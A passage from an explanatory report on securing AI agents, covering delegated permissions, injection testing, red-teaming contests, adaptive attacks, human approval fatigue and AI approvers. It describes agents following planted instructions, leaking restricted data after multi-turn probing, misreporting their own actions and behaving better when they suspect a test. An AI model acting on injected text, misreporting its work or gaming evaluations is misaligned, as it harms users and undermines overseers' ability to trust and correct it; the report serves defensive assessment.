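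Distance is also a poor measure of potential damage. Parisel acknowledges that the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The model would therefore score a patching agent that reads the firewall logs the same as one that erases them. It also ignores time, so it can flag two permissions that the agents would never hold on the same day. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and has not tried it on a real one. To apply it, staff would first have to map every resource, approval and link between agents. A deployer could still use the central idea without the formula by checking, for each approving agent, who can write to the resources it reads.

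### Agents that serve several people

IMDA points out that authentication systems are usually designed for a single person and don't work well for an agent that acts for several users with different permissions. Suppose a team adds an agent to its shared chat channel. Ana, from human resources, is allowed to read salary files, but Ben, an engineer, is not. If the agent has everyone's permissions combined, Ben can use it to read the salaries. If it has only the permissions that all members share, it can't help Ana with work that requires those files.

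Applying the rights of whoever is asking is a compromise, but it can still expose the figures to Ben. He can read the agent's reply to Ana in the channel, and the agent may still have the figures in its memory when he asks a question the next day. To prevent this, the deployer would have to check each reply against the rights of everyone who can see it and keep a separate memory for each user, which would remove much of the convenience of a shared agent.

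Withdrawing access is difficult too. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets people keep using a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If two managers have each authorised a department to use an agent, the department keeps access when one of them leaves. This avoids needless disruption, but work the departing manager started may still need to stop. The agent may also still hold summaries of files that only that manager could open.

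### Agents that create other agents

A main agent often divides its work among sub-agents, and access should narrow with each delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that a sub-agent receive only the part of its parent's access that its task requires. It also suggests separate limits on which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that can safely use a tool may be a poor judge of who else should have it. IMDA advises making authorisations non-transferable, so the parent would have to request a new, narrower credential instead of handing over its own. The agencies want delegations to have an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants.

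Current standards don't fully support narrowing permissions as agents delegate work. According to *Bounded Agents*, an OAuth token can record a chain of users and agents, but the infrastructure does not work out and enforce a smaller set of permissions at each step. *AI Identity* reports that there is no standard format for such chains, which both a US government project and industry guidance describe as a barrier to adoption by companies. Some research systems use Macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. These guarantee that a sub-agent has no more access than its parent, but they can't determine how much access it needs.

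That choice often falls to the main agent's model, and models tend to grant more access than sub-agents need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on tasks in which it had to create sub-agents and choose their tools and files. Its precision, meaning the share of granted access that was necessary, was 59.9% for tools and 35.4% for files and folders. The researchers then trained it on 2,871 examples derived from written procedures that specify what each step requires. Precision rose to 73.3% for tools and 59.5% for files and folders, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 56.6%.

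Narrower access therefore did not make the agents less useful, at least on this benchmark. The specialised training raised the precision of file permissions, but training on general examples of agents working together reduced it to 22.4%, so a model that learns to delegate does not automatically learn to restrict access. Even after the specialised training, about two in five file permissions were unnecessary. Precision also doesn't count permissions that a sub-agent needed but never received. Because an injected instruction could influence which permissions the main agent chooses, software outside the model still has to set the upper limit on access.

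Information about what a sub-agent has done must also pass back to its parent. If a sub-agent reads a confidential file and returns a summary, the parent's own path may show no contact with sensitive data. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the parent should at least inherit the highest sensitivity level and any barriers the sub-agent triggered. They leave open whether a sub-agent's violation should also count against its parent.

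Stopping sub-agents can also be difficult. Zhou and Zhang warn that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan. *Overlaying Governance* includes an optional limit on how many times agents may pass authority on. Even with a limit of three levels, a main agent could have 155 sub-agents if each agent created five. If the user withdrew permission, the system would have to find and stop all of them.

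## Testing an agent's security before deployment

To check before launch that cancelling a task stops every sub-agent, a deployer can start a large job in a test environment and cancel it halfway through. A security assessment contains many such checks. The assessor works out who might attack the agent and how, traces where outsiders' text can travel, and tests each control along those routes. Testers then attack the whole system as a real adversary would, which is called red teaming. Finally, someone in the organisation has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the controls.

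Tests of single controls usually give more definite results than red teaming, because how often a model obeys a hostile email depends on the skill of the person who wrote it. Skilled attackers have repeatedly succeeded far more often than standard tests indicated.

### Threat models and data tracing

A threat model for an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds would include at least two attackers. A dishonest customer might claim a refund for something they never bought, and a stranger might hide instructions in an email to obtain other people's addresses. Both attacks would arrive by email, but a cap on refunds would not protect the addresses.

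Assessors can start from public lists of threats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend material from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and ATLAS, a catalogue by the American research organisation MITRE of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications as well as an older list for language model applications. The top-ten lists help assessors notice categories of risk they have overlooked, and ATLAS helps them work out the sequence of steps an attacker might take. The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list concentrate on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that only agents make possible. Public lists also leave out weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as a queue for large refunds that nobody checks at weekends.

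For systems with many connected parts, the agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts start with the losses the organisation cannot accept and work back to the actions that could cause them. For example, two agents might each refund the same order because neither has access to the other's work. Every component would be working as designed, so inspecting them one by one would not reveal the problem.

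Tracing data can reveal less obvious routes into the system. The refund agent might save a summary of each email in the customer's record, and another agent might read that record a month later to prepare a letter. Text from outsiders can then reach the letter-writing agent even though it never opens an email. A tester can check the trace by putting an unusual, harmless phrase in an email and searching for it in the other agents' inputs. If the phrase appears somewhere unexpected, the diagram of the system is wrong.

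### Testing each control

IMDA advises deployers to test whether an agent completes its task, follows procedures, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. Testers should examine every step as well as the final output. They should repeat each test, because an agent may act differently on the same input. They should also test agents together, including with one of them compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add chaos testing, in which testers break parts of the system to see how the rest responds.

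Tests of system-level controls need few repetitions. For the refund agent, a tester would request a refund slightly above the limit, one to a different card and one with an expired credential. A single refusal in each case is good evidence that the control works, if the tester uses the configuration that will go live.

Software that detects injections is harder to test because it can both miss attacks and raise false alarms. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, and took 32,187 of the injections from real websites. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the general-purpose models they tested, but it wrongly flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 5% but, judging by its scores, missed about a fifth of the attacks.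 A small detector that the team trained on such pairs did better overall, with false alarms on 1.35% to 7.4% of clean text pages. At those rates, an agent that opened 1,000 harmless pages a day would still set off between 14 and 74 false alarms. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so the detector may do worse on pages from elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Organisations can therefore infer little about how an agent will behave from its underlying model's success at detecting injections.

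Tests also have to cover ordinary work, when nobody is attacking the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine office tasks, and each institute ran every task ten times per agent. In one task, an assistant arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes include a reminder to consider suing that company, and the assistant should send this reminder only to colleagues.

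The researchers scored each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. The agents met most of these, but the share of runs that met all of them ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. On one task in Singapore's tests, two of the agents did everything the user asked in all ten runs but mishandled data each time, which a deployer that measured only completed work would have missed.

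An agent can also look safe because it fails early. For example, it can't leak anything in an email it never sends. Baek and colleagues therefore counted how often a safety criterion never came into play, which was 19.1% of the time for one agent on the Korean tasks. They also found that some agents' claims did not match their actions, so testers need to check the connected systems to see what an agent did instead of relying on its account.

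The institutes shared the tasks and scoring criteria but built their test environments separately, and the results differed. The best agent on Singapore's six tasks was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's. Each environment had 60 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A company that relies on a vendor's test results should expect similar uncertainty about how the agent will perform on its own systems.

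### Knovel's test of City Developments' agent

City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that managers use to ask about the company's buildings, hotels and finances. Each manager is allowed to see only certain kinds of data. A supervising agent checks the user's role and passes the question to a specialist agent for that subject. Before launch, the company had Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, test whether users could get around these limits.

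According to the *CityInsights* case study, Knovel used seven accounts and four data domains, which gave 28 combinations to check. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked ordinary questions about data they were allowed to see, then gradually moved to indirect questions about other domains. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Testers also offered partly correct information to see whether the agent would correct it. They had to compare the agent's answers with those that authorised accounts received to tell leaked figures from invented ones.

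The agent generally blocked direct requests, and it refused an indirect question at the start of a conversation. But it complied when testers asked the same question after several legitimate requests. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording was enough by itself, so the agent would have passed a test plan that tried each one separately.

The case study describes a rule that blocks requests for data in domains the user cannot access, before the system retrieves anything. If conventional software had applied this rule to every database query, the tone of the earlier conversation should not have mattered. The failure suggests that access depended partly on how a model interpreted the question, so the rule was closer to a prompt-level control than its description implies.

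City Developments' system was then repaired and tested again. The repairs closed the route around the access limits, but the agent had begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained this properly before the repairs. Knovel found this only because it reran tests that the agent had already passed.

The work covered about 1,000 interactions and took roughly 240 hours of Knovel's time, including the retest, plus 50 hours of City Developments' time. A large company can spare that time, but it is a lot for a small firm with a dozen agents. The case study is good evidence that a security flaw existed and that the retest no longer found it. However, it does not report how many attempts got through or how many account and domain combinations failed, so there is no leak rate to compare with other systems.

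### The Google and Singapore government sandbox

Google and three Singapore government agencies tested computer-use agents for about four months from August 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. The website-checking agent found inactive pages and filler text that testers had planted. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the chatbot-testing agent entered its prompts with almost full accuracy.

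The social assistance agent had more trouble with personal data. Testers gave it details that the application did not need, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in "a significant number of cases", according to IMDA. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to enter everything it had received. A deployer could address that assumption with a clearer instruction, but withholding the unnecessary details would be more reliable.

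The testers also planted hostile instructions where each agent might encounter them. For the website and social assistance agents, they used page content such as advertisements. The chatbot-testing agent had to read replies from other companies' chatbots, so the team built a malicious chatbot. IMDA reports that the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when told to. The social assistance agent also occasionally mistook text on a page for instructions and visited other, potentially malicious sites. IMDA suggests limiting such agents to a list of approved websites, which would block these visits even when the model follows a hostile instruction.

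The accounts from IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and Fintech News Singapore describe these failures only in words such as "some" and "occasionally". An agent that follows a planted instruction once in five attempts needs much tighter limits than one that does so once in five thousand, but "occasionally" might describe either. Google also develops AI agents, so the exercise was not an independent audit.

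The model's default content filters blocked some of the hostile test prompts and interrupted the work. Anyone who tests an agent with such prompts may need to have the filters relaxed, but the agent they test will then differ from the one the public will use.

### The arithmetic of attack success rates

Security tests usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also reports success within N attempts, which counts a test case as a success if at least one of N attempts works. This measure is often more relevant to a company, because an attacker who fails can usually try again, for example by sending another email.

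If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

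Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending a failed email may achieve little, so the formula can overstate the risk. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

Even a long run of failed attacks can miss a success rate high enough to matter. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 failures, a tester therefore cannot confidently rule out a success rate just under 1%, which would still give an attacker with 100 attempts a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

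An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts, which the paper uses as its denominator, but 12.8% of submissions. A vendor that quotes a rate should state what it counted and, as *AutoPI* (2026) recommends, how many attempts the attacker had.

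### Red-teaming competitions

Most companies can learn more about human attackers' skill from public competitions than they could by themselves. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside data worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The organisers then built a benchmark from a subset of the attacks, which succeeded against most models on nearly every behaviour tested, within ten queries.

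Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest with a harder target. Its 464 participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply, so that a user who read only the reply would notice nothing. Across the 13 models, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An average attack success rate can hide differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score, but at least one attack succeeded in each of the other 13. A deployer should pay more attention to results from scenarios that resemble its own use than to the overall score. For most models, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

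The rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in a company's daily use. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing a company would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems too strong, because a criminal who stands to gain millions might work harder than people competing for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. Employees of several companies whose models were tested helped write the paper, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

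The contest also shows why the choice of test attacks matters. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the benchmark attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An assessor who tests a strong agent with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look safer than it is.

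### Attackers who adapt

By autumn 2026, old attacks rarely worked on the newest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the same competition platform succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Part of that improvement may be specific to those attacks, since the organisers had shared successful ones with the developers of the affected models.

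A real attacker can change an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences by revising failed attacks. Kurakin and colleagues summarise the results as a rise in attack success from nearly 0% to over 90%. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with injections collected from real websites. These succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When software ran each attack, examined why it failed and revised it, up to a fixed number of attempts, success rose to 78.8% on average and 95.4% against the weakest agent. The software could examine the agent's actions and reset the environment after each failure, which an outside attacker usually cannot do, but an attacker could rehearse on a private copy of a widely sold agent.

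The attacker's goal matters as much as the attacker's persistence. Benchmarks often set a fixed goal unrelated to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also tested goals that were close to the user's task and would make its result incorrect. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models on AgentDojo, counting only runs in which the agent reached the planted text.

| Model | Fixed goal, 1 attempt | Fixed goal, 3 attempts | Nearby goal, 1 attempt | Nearby goal, 3 attempts |
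|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

With a fixed goal and one attempt, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally secure. With a nearby goal, attacks succeeded four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. A company choosing between them for invoice processing would care more about nearby goals, because a slightly altered amount is what a fraudster would want. The success rates for three attempts are a little lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts (35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol), probably because some cases resist repeated attempts.

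Models were much better at resisting similar goals that were clearly harmful. The success rate of a single attack attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 13.7% to 2.1%. This fits an argument by Kurakin and colleagues that a model may refuse an injected instruction because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise follow instructions in untrusted text. To separate recognising harm from resisting injected instructions, they built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a random and usually harmless action. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker's goal is to make it record health measurements.

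The attacker is a group of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. It succeeded even against models that had done well on public benchmarks, and every model's resistance fell markedly as the attacker became more capable. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers have acquired better models. The team switched off the Gemini models' external protections, so the results concern the models and not the finished products.

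An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tested its own defence and others with a published tool for adaptive attacks. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Deployers should likewise check that a red team is capable, for example by having it attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the team cannot break that copy, its failure to break the real agent is not evidence that the agent is secure.

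### Changes after the test and agents that recognise it

A test result applies to a particular model with particular tools, permissions and data. IMDA recommends test environments that closely mirror live use, but it also warns against giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. The Korean institute faced this problem with the chat service Slack. Because Slack is difficult to copy, the institute ran its agents in a real workspace, where actual users could see anything they posted. A company could reduce the danger by creating a separate workspace for tests, but that workspace would lack the years of half-relevant messages that make the company's own workspace difficult for an agent to handle.

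Agents also change after approval, so the deployer should rerun the tests whenever a change triggers a new risk review. This requires keeping the tests and a record of the exact configuration that passed. The rerun should include tests unrelated to the change, as the problem with explanations at City Developments shows.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get good results. Baek and colleagues report behaviour suggesting that agents were aware of the simulation, although the institutes used realistic tools and tried to disguise local web addresses and file paths. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and running more trials will not correct the error.

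Testers can make an agent less likely to detect that it is being tested by using realistic records, including irrelevant ones, and by varying the timing and setting of the tests, as the agencies recommend. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in early live use. Tests of system-level controls avoid most of the detection problem, because a control such as a payment limit works the same way whether or not the model detects the test. A tester can also bypass the model and send a request over the limit directly to the payment system.

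### Standards and certification

Assessors have no agreed pass mark for agents. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2026 that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing. It considers established standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST, still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. A vendor's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the company manages information security, but it doesn't measure how often the vendor's agent follows planted instructions.

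The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also refer readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on zero trust, the principle that a network should verify every request, including those from inside it. Both predate the current generation of agents and leave the details of an agent test to the assessor. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped write a more specific work, the paper by Dziemian and colleagues. The centre and the UK's AI Security Institute both received the full set of attacks from that contest.

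For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field most needed. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-level red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The ranking is still useful evidence that people in the field regard such protocols as unfinished.

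Singapore has a growing collection of individual tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 30 from 2025 and 2026, most of which pair a company or public body with one outside tester. They cover City Developments, hospitals, banks and recruiters, but many concern chatbots or document tools. Others can learn from the test design in a case study, but it does not certify that the same product would be safe with another customer's data and permissions.

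A buyer shown a certificate or test report should check which version of the agent the tester examined, which tools the agent had, and whether the attackers could adapt their methods. The buyer should also ask who paid for the test and whether the tester was free to publish failures.

### Deciding on the residual risk

Nobody can test every email an attacker might write, and the competitions and adaptive tests support the agencies' view, at least for the model's behaviour, that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" with current methods.

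An assessment can still establish with confidence that an agent cannot reach a database, that a known attack no longer works, or that staff can shut the system down within a minute. It can also show that an agent is unfit for use, because one successful attack disproves a claim that the agent is secure.

The decision is easier if the deployer assumes that an injection will eventually succeed and works out how much damage it could do. If the payment system limits the refund agent to $200 per refund and 50 refunds a day, an attacker with complete control of the agent could take at most $10,000 a day until someone noticed. A large retailer might accept that risk and insure against it. If the same agent could also export the records of a million customers, even an attack success rate of 0.1% would not be very reassuring, and the retailer would do better to remove that access than to pay for more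 tests.

Whoever accepts the risk should record the reasons, including the worst loss they considered, the configuration tested, the number and skill of the attackers, and any untested attack routes. For the refund agent, a tester could confirm both limits in an afternoon. Testers would need about 3,000 attacks, all unsuccessful, to show with reasonable confidence that fewer than one in a thousand would succeed, and that result might not hold against a better attacker.

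## Human approval, monitoring and staged rollout

An attacker who takes over the refund agent can steal up to its limit every day until someone notices, so the total loss depends on how well people supervise the live agent. A deployer can require human approval for certain actions, monitor the agent, stop it when something goes wrong, and start with a few users so that early mistakes stay small. Approval is the most familiar of these controls, but measurements from coding agents suggest that it works badly when the agent asks for it often.

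### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- **high-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could create legal liability
- **irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
- **unusual actions**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
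- **actions a user has chosen to check**, such as purchases above an amount the user sets

A deployer that has already sorted its work into risk tiers will have much of the list of actions that need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when approval is needed. An agent that misjudges an action can also misjudge whether to ask about it, and an attacker could use a hidden instruction to tell it that the manager has already agreed. The approval check should therefore be built into the software that runs the agent's tools, which can hold a payment until a person responds.

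Designers also have to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the reviewers are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. An overnight job may then stall, so a company that needs it finished by morning will have to pay someone to be on call.

IMDA says reviewers need a short, clear request that states the risk, with extra information such as a confidence score where it helps. A refund request might read, "Refund $180 to a card that the customer did not use for this order." A reviewer could miss that mismatch in 200 lines of logs. A yes or no is enough for a simple request, but IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a complex plan before it runs and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions.

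A short request relies on a summary, and if a misled agent writes that summary, it may mislead the reviewer too. Gekker and colleagues propose interfaces that let reviewers open the details behind a summary and check it against the raw data. For a payment, the deployer can also have the payment system supply the amount and recipient, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them.

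### CodeBuddy's default permissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent developed CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. The agent can plan, write, test and deploy code. CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the type of action, according to IMDA.

| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and folder lists | No approval | Not applicable |
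| Editing files | Approval | Until the session ends |
| Running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval | Not stated |
| Calling outside tools through MCP | Allow, ask or deny, depending on the rules set | Depends on the rules, with a trust check when a user first connects a server |

Engineers and organisations can adjust the defaults for each project. They might let the agent make routine edits to an internal documentation site without asking, while a project with access to passwords or live systems should have stricter settings. When the agent proposes a complex command, CodeBuddy also explains it in plain language. In IMDA's example, it explains that a long database command will save a compressed backup in a specified folder and leave the original data unchanged.

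Approval to edit files expires with the session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent, which is odd because a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent partly makes up for this by checking approved commands for signs of tampering. For example, an engineer might permanently approve a command that downloads documentation from a certain website. If the agent later proposes adding a second command to the download that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This protection works only if the monitoring software detects the addition. A permission that covered only the exact original command would not need that software, but engineers would have to answer more requests.

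Letting the agent read without approval suits some projects better than others. Reading can't damage the code, but it can bring passwords or an attacker's text into the agent's context. IMDA reports no figures on how often Tencent's engineers reject a request or how many harmful commands the defaults have stopped.

### How often reviewers notice danger

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic reported that they accepted 93% of requests in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and later gave the figure as 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

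People seem to supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reported that this share passes 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That can work well for code in a private project, but an interruption comes too late once an agent has made a payment or sent an email.

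These figures don't measure whether reviewers notice a dangerous request. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

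Testers who had seen few requests refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it, may account for some of the rest, and some testers may not have understood the commands. The study does not separate these causes, although they need different remedies, such as fewer requests to reduce fatigue and reviewers with the expertise to understand the commands.

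The testers had no work of their own at risk, so engineers might be more careful with a company's live database. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, reviewers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did would still have approved about 59% of them.

People engage more with plans than with individual steps. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of those rejections were probably changes of mind about the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that users read the plans. According to IMDA, the payments company Ant International is trying an approach that relies on such reading. Staff describe a task, then read and confirm a plain-language specification of the steps and constraints before software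 turns it into code. Compliance officers who can't read code can then review the procedure once, before it runs many times.

### The cost of reviewing every request

A company with 200 agents that each make 30 requests a day would need

200 × 30 × 1 minute = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

of review every day if each request took a minute. That would occupy more than 12 people for a full eight-hour day without a break. A minute is ample for a request to read a file, but a reviewer who has to compare a payment with a contract might need five.

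| Share of requests that need approval | Requests a day | Hours at 1 minute each | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 10% | 600 | 10 | 50 |
| 1% | 60 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose that six of the company's 6,000 daily requests were dangerous. If its reviewers had the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers, their 100 hours of work would stop fewer than one of the six on average. Sending reviewers only the 60 riskiest requests would give them time to investigate each one properly, but this works only if the dangerous requests are among them. Anthropic's study did not test whether reviewers with fewer requests and more time would do better.

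The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review every output when agents run in parallel and influence one another. It also warns that approvals which people click through without checking can create an "illusion of oversight". A company might then give an agent wider access than it otherwise would because it believes a person is checking the agent's work.

Gekker and colleagues suggest letting agents proceed provisionally while a reviewer decides, with software that reverses the action if the reviewer rejects it. For example, an agent could make its changes in a copy of a database, and the system would merge them only after approval. The agent would no longer have to wait, but the reviewer would still have as much to read. If the reviewer rejects an action after the agent has taken ten more steps that depend on it, the system has to undo those too, so deployers would need to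 limit how far an agent can get ahead of its reviewer.

### What override rates and response times reveal

IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers as well as the agent. It warns that a low override rate (how often people reject or change what the agent proposes) may mean people are rubber-stamping requests, and that short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

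A low override rate can also mean that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. Leaving aside good requests that people reject by mistake,

override rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests that reviewers catch

Two very different situations can therefore produce the same rate.

| | Bad requests per 1,000 | Share caught | Override rate | Bad actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
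| Good agent, careful reviewer | 10 | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10% | 1% | 90 |

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats the 93% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that human approval is not a meaningful safety control. The rate alone can't show this, because it would be just as high if 93% of requests were harmless and users caught all the others. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence because it measured the catch rate directly.

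A deployer can run the same kind of test on its own staff. Suppose a company planted 30 harmful requests among its 6,000 daily requests. At a minute each, these would add at most half an hour of reviewing a day, and within two weeks the company would have a fair estimate of how many its reviewers catch. The software must never carry out a planted request, even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers might start to assume that any strange request is a test, so they should escalate planted requests in the same way as real ones.

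Response times are useful mainly at the extremes. Nobody can check a supplier's bank details in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes twenty minutes may have been away from their desk. IMDA suggests no threshold for either indicator. This is sensible because a normal time for approving a file edit would be worryingly short for approving a payment.

Neither indicator covers decisions that never reach a reviewer. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. According to IMDA, the company trains recruiters to expect errors such as agents misreading an unusual career path. But if a recruiter looks only at the highest-ranked candidates, a good applicant whom the agent ranked 300th will not appear in any override statistics. An audit would have to include a sample of the low-ranked applications.

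### Agents that check other agents

When people can't review everything an agent does, another AI model might be able to review some of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval only when the stakes are high. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before those tasks start.

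Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of a model acting as approver. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Software allows actions on a fixed safe list, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder.
2. For anything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
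4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
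| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

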